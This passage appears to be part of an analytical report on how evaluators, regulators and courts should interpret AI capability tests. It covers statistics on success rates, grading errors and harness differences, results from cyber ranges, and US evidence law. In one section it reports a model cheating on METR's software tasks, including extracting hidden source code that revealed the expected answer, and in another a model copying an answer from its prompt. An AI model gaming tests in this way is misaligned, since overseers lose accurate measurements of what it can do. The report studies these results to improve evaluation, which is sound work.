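If all three are true, the model can do the task under those conditions, however many times it has failed. Suppose a regulator records one success in fifty attempts, and the model then fails all fifty of the developer's attempts. These failures suggest that the success rate is low, but the model can still do the task. The regulator's result is also weak evidence of a high rate, since one success in fifty is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.6%.

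Luck matters when a task is easy to guess. A model that knows nothing has a 25% chance of answering a four-option question correctly, so one correct answer shows very little. But luck is not a plausible explanation for success in a long attack on a computer network.

### Was the score correct?

An expert can test the first premise by grading the saved work again. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) did this for five models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade against expert answers. They could re-grade 97 tasks. Across the five models, re-grading changed 36 of 102 recorded passes to failures and 8 recorded failures to passes.

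Sediqin and colleagues ran the grading scripts five times on the same files and got the same verdict every time, so random grading doesn't explain the disagreements. The saved files or the original grading environment may have differed, so the second verdict isn't necessarily right. The problem was smaller on Terminal-Bench, where re-grading failed to confirm 24 of 180 recorded passes.

Some tasks are much harder to pass by mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a model succeeds there only by recovering the password hash of one administrator account. A hash is a long code computed from a password. A model has practically no chance of guessing the hash, and the grader only has to compare the model's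 answer with the correct value.

### Did the model earn it?

A correct answer may not come from the model's own work. Sediqin and colleagues traced each correct value to a command's output, material given to the agent, or text the agent had simply typed. The share of passes without traceable computation ranged from 1 in 22 for Claude Opus 5 to 10 in 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another language model made most of these judgments, but the researchers checked all those about GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and agreed with them.

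In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out how to annotate a genetic variant. It received full marks, and re-grading confirmed the pass. But the model had copied the answer from the prompt, so its success is no evidence that it can do the analysis.

The models that solved Zero Energy probably didn't use a leaked solution. AISI said that models solved it "the first time we used it" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), so no earlier solutions were in circulation. The models had no internet access, and AISI gave them only an objective.

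### Do the conditions match the legal question?

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and its twelfth ended early because of an infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

These results leave little doubt that the two newer models can do the task, but the task was narrower than breaking into a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but nobody was watching for attacks or responding to them. A Windows feature that protects credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking in from outside. AISI described this starting point as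 "assumed compromise".

How much each condition matters depends on the legal rule. If a duty depends on the model's underlying capability, the regulator has good reason to test without safeguards. If it depends on what members of the public can do with the product, a success without safeguards isn't conclusive. According to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026), AISI cautioned that its results do not reflect public use of the models. The router fault would matter most under a rule about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network.

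Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve the results, and The Jakarta Post quotes AISI's description of them as "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his warning that the results don't prove that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization". AISI tested only one network, and that claim would be about how often AI succeeds across many.

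### How much can failures exclude?

If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

Ten attempts are therefore a poor way to look for a rare ability:

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 10 attempts | Chance of no success in 50 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 299 |
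| 5% | 60% | 8% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 30% | 3% | almost zero | 9 |

The formula also works in reverse. After n failures and no successes, the highest rate that the data leave open at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all fifty of its independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 5.8%. The approximation 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, gives 6%. Fifty failures would therefore be good evidence that the model's success rate is below 10%, but poor evidence that it cannot do the task at all.

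A small test would probably miss a 1% success rate, but a user with 100 tries at that rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy was $168, according to Help Net Security. If each try cost that much, 100 tries would cost $16,800. The 63% figure assumes that a failed try has no consequences, but a real defender might notice the first attack and block the rest.

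### When the attempts are not independent

Attempts are not always independent. For example, repeating a deterministic run with the same seed adds no evidence, and a broken tool can make every attempt fail. If there is a 10% chance that the set-up is broken in this way, the chance of seeing no success is at least 10%, however many attempts the evaluator makes.

The choice of tasks matters too. Suppose a model always solves a tenth of the tasks in some domain and never solves the others. An evaluator draws ten tasks at random and runs the model five times on each. The chance of no success is 0.9^10, or 35%, because the extra attempts at each task add no information. Treating the fifty attempts as independent would wrongly give 0.5%.

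If the legal question concerns only those ten tasks, differences in difficulty are less of a problem. For a given average success rate, uneven rates make at least one success more likely, so the 5.8% bound on the average still holds. But five failures at one task exclude only success rates above about 45% on that task, so a developer could report fifty failures without having shown that its model is bad at any particular one of the ten.

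### Failures under one set-up

Even a very long series of failures does not show how a model would perform in a different set-up. AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests on a set of shorter cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

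AISI was similarly cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy. According to Infobae, AISI thinks the model might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. The model could also be capable of occasional success and have failed every attempt by chance. Twelve failures in a row, for example, would rule out only success rates above 22%.

The security company Irregular's September 2026 report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found no successful attacks by that model on fully hardened targets. By December the same model had solved Zero Energy, a network that AISI also described as hardened. Both findings may be right, because the targets differed and AISI's network had the weaknesses described above. Still, the second finding is evidence against treating the first as proof that the model couldn't attack hardened networks.

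### Three successes in ten, then six

AISI's results on an earlier range, The Last Ones, show that ten attempts reveal little about a success rate. The range simulates a corporate network with around 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

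Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a version of the same model saved further into its development), which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The table shows exact 95% intervals, which include every success rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one, and a result at least as low, would each have at least a 2.5% chance.

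| Model and range | Successes | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.3% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 6.7% to 65.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 71.5% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 73.5% to 100% |

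The success rate on The Last Ones doubled, but the two intervals overlap widely and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37. Chance could easily explain the difference, though with ten attempts each, the test would detect a true difference between 30% and 60% only about 12% of the time. The first success was enough to establish the existence claim, provided the three premises held. But 3 successes in 10 would not prove that the rate was above a legal limit of 10%, because a model with a rate of exactly 10% would do at least that well about 7% of the time.

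A bare count of failures on The Last Ones leaves out how far the failed attempts got. The first version completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, so its seven failures must have averaged about 18. It was still making progress as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected better results with a higher limit.

The first version never completed Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to cross first. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. That proves nothing about what the earlier version could do, so anyone relying on an existence claim has to identify the exact version they tested. AISI notes that its estimates of what frontier models can do may change noticeably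 with a later version of the same model.

Published counts can also change. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gave AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones as 2 successes in 10 attempts, while AISI's May post gave 3 in 10 without explaining the change. Either count supports the claim that GPT-5.5 can complete the attack, but anyone arguing about its success rate would need to know why the count changed.

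### Do recorded passes repeat?

An agent that passes a task once may fail it on another run. Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. It passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. Across all attempts it succeeded 19.3% of the time, so it must have passed the other 12 tasks in about two of five runs on average. A single run through the 87 tasks would therefore show about 17 passes on average and miss about seven of the 24 tasks that the agent could pass.

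Five runs are too few to show that an agent can never pass a task or that it always will. An agent with a 5% success rate would fail all five more than three-quarters of the time, so Sonnet 4.6 may have been able to pass more than 24 tasks. Five passes in a row exclude only success rates below about 55%, so it may not have been fully reliable on all 12 of the tasks it passed every time.

The measured instability varied between sets of runs. In this experiment, 25.3% of tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail. In a separate set of five runs on 50 of the same tasks, 46.0% did. Sediqin and colleagues would have expected about 13 unstable tasks among the 50 but found 23. This difference is a good reason not to treat either percentage as a fixed property of the model.

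In the most extreme case, Gemini 3.6 Flash received full marks on a task and then scored zero in all five repeats. Re-grading had confirmed the original pass, and the researchers found no sign of copying or fabrication. If the true success rate was 10%, five failures in a row would happen 59% of the time, so they would be weak evidence against the original pass. If there was independent reason to think the rate was 50%, five failures would happen only 3% of the time, and it would be worth rechecking the original pass and whether the set-up had changed.

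### Regression to the mean

When an agent passes a task once, its success rate on that task is, on average, lower than the result suggests, because the pass came partly from ability and partly from luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run. Likewise, tasks the agent has failed once tend to have a higher success rate than the failure suggests. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

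For example, take 100 tasks, of which an agent solves half with a probability of 80% and half with a probability of 20%. In the first run it passes about 50 tasks, 40 from the easier half and 10 from the harder half. When it repeats those 50, it passes about 34, because 40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2 = 34. When it repeats the 50 it failed, it passes about 16. Its total is still 50, and its ability hasn't changed. In general, the chance that a task passed once will pass again is

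p̄ + σ_b² / p̄

where p̄ is the average success rate and σ_b² the variance between tasks. Here that is 0.5 + 0.09/0.5, or 68%.

Sediqin and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Among tasks with mixed results, scores fell after a recorded pass and rose after a recorded failure, while the average over all tasks barely changed. They acknowledge that much of this follows from the definition of mixed results, because a task that starts with a pass can qualify only if a later run scores lower. The size of those rises and falls therefore doesn't measure how much recorded passes exaggerate an agent's ability.

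Regression to the mean could mislead a tribunal if a regulator repeated only the tasks that the developer had reported as failures. The model would pass some of them even if the developer had reported honestly. Regression to the mean also affects which model a regulator chooses to investigate. Suppose a regulator tests 20 models that all have a true success rate of 10%, with 50 independent attempts each. The highest-scoring model will record 9 or more successes about 70% of the time, but another 50 attempts with that model will average 5 successes.

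### False passes

Grading errors matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 0.5% of failed attempts. A model that fails 1,000 times will appear to succeed about five times, and the chance of at least one false pass is over 99%. With 50 failed attempts, the chance is still about 22%. Running more attempts makes a rare ability easier to find, but it also makes a model without the ability more likely to appear to have it.

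If the grader never fails a genuine success, the share of recorded passes that are genuine is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

where f is the false-pass rate. With f at 0.5%, about 96% of passes are genuine for a model with a true success rate of 10%. The share falls to 67% at a true rate of 1%, and to 17% at 0.1%.

In the invented case, random errors at this rate could not plausibly produce the regulator's nine successes. A faulty grader on one or two tasks could, because it might pass the same wrong answer every time. An expert can check for this by reading the nine successful transcripts and grading the saved work by another method. Confirming one of the nine successes is enough to support an existence claim.

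## How closely do independent evaluators reproduce each other's results?

Outside evaluators usually get close to the developer's score on simple question-and-answer tests. On agent tests, two competent evaluators can get scores that differ by tens of percentage points because they use different scaffolds, harnesses or scoring rules. More runs do not close these gaps. There appears to be no published estimate of how much evaluators' results typically differ when they test for dangerous capabilities.

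### Developers' scores and outside scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, with scores from its own runs. For each developer, it used the best model released between 2023 and 2025 that it had also tested. Most of the reported scores were close to its own, and it concluded that developers rarely overstate them systematically. But GPQA is among the easiest tests to reproduce, because the questions and answers are fixed and evaluators choose little more than the prompt, the sampling settings and how to read off the model's answer.

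Anthropic's score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not match Epoch AI's. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of the test, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points either way. If the true rate was 55%, the score from a single run would have a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, so 65% would be almost three standard deviations too high, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Epoch AI suspects different settings but cannot say which, because evaluators often don't report the prompt and temperature they used.

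Four popular harnesses use different prompts for GPQA Diamond, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference within the noise for such a short test. Prompts mattered more before developers trained models to reason at length, so the prompt could still explain the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

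Agent tests give evaluators many more choices. Changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. Even the interface used to send requests can affect scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on the same benchmark from its newer interface, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on τ-bench.

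Evaluators may not even run the same tasks. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

### The same open model from different hosts

Many evaluators pay a hosting company to run open-weight models instead of downloading and running them themselves. Epoch AI tested five open models on GPQA Diamond through various hosts, averaging four runs for each, to see how much the choice of host matters. Scores differed between hosts for every model, and the differences were larger for some models than for others.

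Many of the causes lay in how the model was served rather than in what it knew. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived, returned empty or unfinished answers, or cut answers off before they reached the advertised limits. In one case, the intermediary OpenRouter failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss to Amazon Bedrock, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

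The experiment overstates the differences that a careful evaluator would report. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and scored those that still failed as wrong answers, because it wanted to show how hosts can distort a test. It normally makes sure that no such errors remain in the scores it publishes.

Results also depend on how soon after release a model is tested. Hosts ran the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, and Epoch AI notes that hosts usually fix bugs in the months after a release. A regulator that tests a model in its first week and again three months later could get a higher score from the same weights.

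A host may also quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. To detect this, an outsider needs a correct copy of the model to compare against, knowledge of the host's inference engine, and access to settings such as the seed, which some hosts don't offer. The developer's own service is a natural reference, but an evaluator whose test is secret may not trust the developer with the questions.

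### What the joint testing exercises measured

Government institutes have tested models together several times through the International Network. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. A later exercise, the network's third and largest, tested agents in two parts, one on cybersecurity and the other on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both.

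AISI, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity tests. The European Commission announced the AI Office's role in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). That role is relevant because the Office may one day re-test models under the AI Act. The three teams ran two open models (Model E and Model F in the report) on 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. Most of the tasks require an agent to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness. The baseline settings were a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

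The three institutes' tests could have shown how closely evaluators agree, but Seah and colleagues do not report how far the institutes' baseline scores differed. The institutes used the baseline to make their set-ups consistent, then divided the work so that each varied different settings. Comparing their later results would therefore mix up the effect of the institute with the effect of the setting.

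Most of the settings made little difference. Agents that lost their Python tool ran Python from the command line instead, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Removing a limit did help in AISI's later tests of stronger models, which suggests that the token-limit result does not generalise. Temperature clearly affected one model, which is Model E in the detailed analysis but is wrongly listed as Model F in the closing findings.

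Results on the exercise's cyber tasks also varied from run to run. On Intercode, Model E had both successes and failures in ten attempts on 49% of tasks, and Model F did on 57%.

Faults in the test environment systematically lowered scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Both models failed another task every time, apparently because the test machine could not reach a website that opened normally in a browser.

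The fraud and leakage tests provide evidence about how often graders disagree. Singapore ran the main tests once for each model and language, and the institutes and two language models graded the transcripts. One language model disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Human graders also sometimes disagreed with each other about the same transcript.

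Even the summary figures don't fully match. Model A's pass rate in English is 57.1% in Canada's appendix and 60% in France's, a difference of four or five tasks out of 156. Singapore ran the English test only once, so the model's randomness is probably not the cause. The two institutes may have differed in how they treated transcripts that graders could not classify.

### Two harnesses on the same day

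ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model's score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with a person. In September 2026, the foundation that runs the benchmark published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, which differed mainly because of the harness.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model keep only the written notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). The table gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort.

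| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC Prize reports one score for each combination and no error bars, so the noise on this test is unknown and may be considerable. With the Standard harness, the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which could be a real effect or a sign that scores vary a lot between runs. Still, the harnesses differ by at least 35.9 points, in the same direction, at all six reasoning levels. In the largest study of coding agents, ten runs with the same set-up never differed by more than 6 points. ARC-AGI-3 is a different kind of test, but its noise would have to be many times greater to explain these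 gaps.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier with another model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's private reasoning and used compaction. The official harness had discarded that reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

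The two organisations disagree about which harness to prefer. OpenAI recommends the settings its products use, because they match how people use the model. ARC Prize wants a common harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and it now publishes both scores. OpenAI's argument is stronger if a legal duty depends on what users can do with a model. But a limit written only as "50% on ARC-AGI-3" would be ambiguous, since GPT-6 Astra at medium effort scores below that with one harness and far above it with the other.

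Readers can easily miss a difference in harness. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made the same comparison. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

### One set of runs, three results

The scoring rule can matter as much as the harness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

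| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is identical in all three rows, but changing the scoring rule multiplies the estimate by more than 20. By comparison, the interval under the usual rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, a factor of eight. That interval reflects uncertainty from limited data, with the scoring rule held fixed. More data of the same kind would narrow it but would not show which rule to use.

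None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be false. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. Counting cheating as success credits the model with skills that the tasks were not meant to test. But in a case about hacking, a regulator might reasonably argue that breaking into a hidden test suite is evidence of the ability in dispute.

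METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so two evaluators who agreed on a scoring rule could still get different results. METR was not fully independent, since OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

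### Versions and safeguards

One product name can refer to more than one model. The o3 model that OpenAI released in 2025 was a different version from the one outside testers had scored before the release. A developer can also update a model behind an online service without announcing it. A regulator and a developer may then both report correct results, but for different models, as the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview showed.

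Safeguards can also make evaluators' results differ. METR received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, presumably without some of the usual protections. An evaluator with only the public version may see many refusals. If the model can solve 40% of a set of tasks and its safeguards block half of all attempts at random, it will score 20% if refusals count as failures.

Benchmarks also change. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, turned out to have errors in about 40% of its original problems and has since been corrected, so two evaluators who both report a FrontierMath score may have used different versions. When Epoch AI combines results from different benchmarks, it now rescales scores from the old version, and it uses the corrected version's score if a model has both.

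In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### The estimate that is missing

The comparisons above show that evaluators' results can differ a great deal, but not how much they usually differ. No published study seems to have estimated this variance between evaluators for dangerous-capability tests. The joint exercise came close, but the institutes divided the work among themselves, and an estimate would have required several of them to repeat the same work.

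The gap matters for the significance tests in the invented case. Suppose that each evaluator's set-up moves its score up or down by a fixed amount, and that these shifts have a standard deviation of s across evaluators. If two evaluators each make T attempts at the same n tasks, the variance of the difference between their scores is

2s² + 2σ_w² / (nT)

More attempts shrink only the second term. The earlier calculation for the same ten tasks assumed that s was zero and gave a z of about 3.2. If s is 4 percentage points, z falls to 1.95, just below the usual threshold of 1.96, and if s is 5 points, z falls to about 1.7. A developer could therefore cast doubt on the regulator's result by proposing a modest value for s, and the regulator would have no published figure to counter it.

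To estimate s, several evaluators would need to build their own set-ups, test the same version of a model on the same tasks and repeat their runs. Three evaluators would be too few. Even if the noise between runs were negligible and the shifts followed a normal distribution, the 95% interval for s would run from about half to six times the observed value. With ten evaluators, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the observed value.

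Regulators could obtain some of this information through technical standards. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that standards should define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, not as identical outputs. Laboratories would report how much their results vary across runs and hardware, and developers would supply test environments that others could run. This would help, but regulators could not tell from one laboratory's variation across its own machines how much a different scaffold would change the score.

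### Should developers release their tests?

Outsiders can check a developer's result only if they have the necessary materials. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues argued in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026) that the most consequential safety claims are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a developer may report that outside testers found no increase in the risk of biological weapons above its threshold, without publishing the test procedure or the reasons for the threshold.

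They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require authors to list every such claim and the evidence behind it. By default, authors would publish the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version. If publishing these would be dangerous, authors would show them to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If that was also impossible, authors could mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or safe to release.

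The last rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it penalizes secrecy without forcing anyone to publish a dangerous test. But the proposal covers only conference papers, and developers make many of their safety claims in system cards and risk reports. Rerunning a developer's code also would not show whether a better scaffold would have raised the score.

To address that weakness, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of only checking the company's. Auditors would have secure access to non-public information, and companies could correct factual errors in the auditors' findings. The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the next, which relies less on what the company says, is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest are not yet feasible.

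The main objection to publishing dangerous-capability tests is that they could help attackers, which is why Vishwarupe and colleagues allow confidential review. Publication can also spoil a test, because developers may train later models on the published tasks, deliberately or not, and an agent with web access may look up the answers. Epoch AI notes that evaluators have to keep updating their lists of blocked websites for this reason. For ordinary benchmarks, Epoch AI publishes its code and the prompt, response and score for each question, but a similar record for a bioweapons test would be much harder to justify.

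These are good reasons not to put such tests on the internet, but they don't justify withholding them from a regulator or an approved auditor. Even with confidential access, a regulator faces a difficult choice of tasks. It can check the reported score directly by reusing the developer's tasks, but the developer may have tuned the model to them. New tasks avoid that problem and can test whether the result holds more widely, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones. A regulator with enough resources should therefore run both.

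## How do courts and regulators treat test results that cannot be repeated exactly?

Neither US federal courts nor EU courts require a test to give identical results every time. In a US federal court, the judge first decides whether the method is reliable enough to admit the evidence. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides how much weight to give it. EU courts have no comparable first step. The Commission has to prove the infringement, and the court considers how reliable its evidence is. Under both systems, variation between runs is more likely to reduce the weight of a re-test than to exclude it.

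### Admissibility and weight

Evidence is admissible if the court may consider it, and its weight is how far it persuades whoever decides the facts. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) allows an expert to testify only if the party calling the expert shows that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the court, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

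A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs expert testimony. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight, which are left to the jury. A judge who doubts that a regulator's expert used a reliable method now has to resolve that doubt before the jury hears the result.

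At this stage, the regulator does not have to show that its result is right. The committee notes in the U.S. Code quote an appeal court's statement that reliability is a lower requirement than "the merits standard of correctness". A judge who finds one expert reliable need not find the opposing expert unreliable, and cannot exclude an expert merely for choosing one accepted test over another. In the invented case, a federal court could therefore admit both the developer's 2 successes in 50 and the regulator's 9 in 50. The notes add that courts seldom reject expert testimony, and quote the Supreme Court's view that cross-examination and contrary evidence are the usual ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence".

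Rule 702 applies in federal trials. State courts have their own rules of evidence, and federal agencies generally don't have to follow the courts' rules in their own hearings.

### Applying the Daubert factors to a re-test

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed five factors that help a judge assess a scientific method. They are whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Judges may consider other factors, and no single factor is decisive.

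A re-test can satisfy the testability factor without reproducing the same text. A claim about a success rate is a prediction of how often new attempts will succeed. If the model's true rate were 18% and attempts were independent, another fifty attempts would produce between 4 and 14 successes about 96% of the time. The developer's expert can check that prediction by running the same tasks with the same scaffold and model version. The expert cannot do this if the regulator keeps the tasks secret even from the expert, or if the developer has deleted that model version.

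The error rate is harder to establish. An expert can estimate one part of it, grading error, by regrading a sample of attempts. This check matters because Sediqin and colleagues could not confirm more than a third of recorded passes on one benchmark. The expert can also calculate sampling error, which depends on the number of tasks and attempts. But nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much scores for dangerous capabilities differ between competent evaluators, and a developer could reasonably say that this error rate matters most. The factor covers a "known or potential" rate, so a court probably wouldn't exclude the re-test for lack of this figure, though the gap would be a good subject for cross-examination.

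The seriousness of the gap depends on what the regulator wants to prove. If the claim is that a behavior occurred at least once, the relevant error is a run wrongly scored as a pass, which the expert can look for in the transcript. An unexplained difference of 5 percentage points between evaluators could change the answer when the regulator claims that the rate exceeds 10%.

The factor on standards and controls currently favours the party attacking the re-test because, according to NIST, consistent practices for evaluating AI are only starting to develop. An expert can make up for some of this with their own controls, such as fixing the number of runs and the scoring rule in advance and keeping every transcript. The scoring rule is especially important because it can greatly change the result. The same set of METR runs with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of either 11.3 hours or over 270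 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating. A court should be suspicious of an expert who chose the scoring rule after seeing the results.

Language model evaluations only partly meet the criteria of peer review and general acceptance. Researchers widely accept repeated sampling with error bars, but they disagree about harnesses, as ARC Prize and OpenAI do. A regulator may also have good reasons not to publish tests for dangerous capabilities, which could leave them without peer review. However, a federal appeal court has held that a lack of peer review is not decisive when widely accepted scientific knowledge supports the expert's opinion.

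Later courts added other considerations, some of which fit re-tests better than the original five. One is whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations. An expert who attributes a 14-point gap to the developer's poor testing needs to have considered chance, different scaffolds, a changed model version and faulty grading. Another is whether the conclusion goes too far beyond the data. Nine successes in a simulated network may support a claim about that network, but they are much weaker evidence about companies in general. Courts also compare the expert's care in the case with their care in ordinary work, so a researcher who normally reports every run should not report only the best of five to the tribunal.

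The notes quote an appeal court as saying that "any step that renders the analysis unreliable" makes the testimony inadmissible, even if the step only misapplies a sound method. An expert who treats five attempts at each of ten tasks as fifty independent observations of general hacking ability would risk having the testimony excluded. If differences between tasks account for half the variance, this error makes a p-value that should be 0.2 come out as 0.025.

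A carefully documented re-test would probably pass Rule 702 even though its results vary between runs. A court would be most likely to exclude a re-test if its expert could not say how many attempts there were, which version of the model was running or how the answers were graded.

### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

A party might try to avoid Rule 702 by submitting a computer's output without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to that output. The law firm Proskauer gives the public comment period as 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Department of Justice had voted against publishing the draft, arguing that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence.

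The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft in May 2026 but held it back for further study. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, also declined to move it forward in June, according to Proskauer. The revised version refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof. The draft note gives convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate as examples. Under the note, courts would also be expected to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

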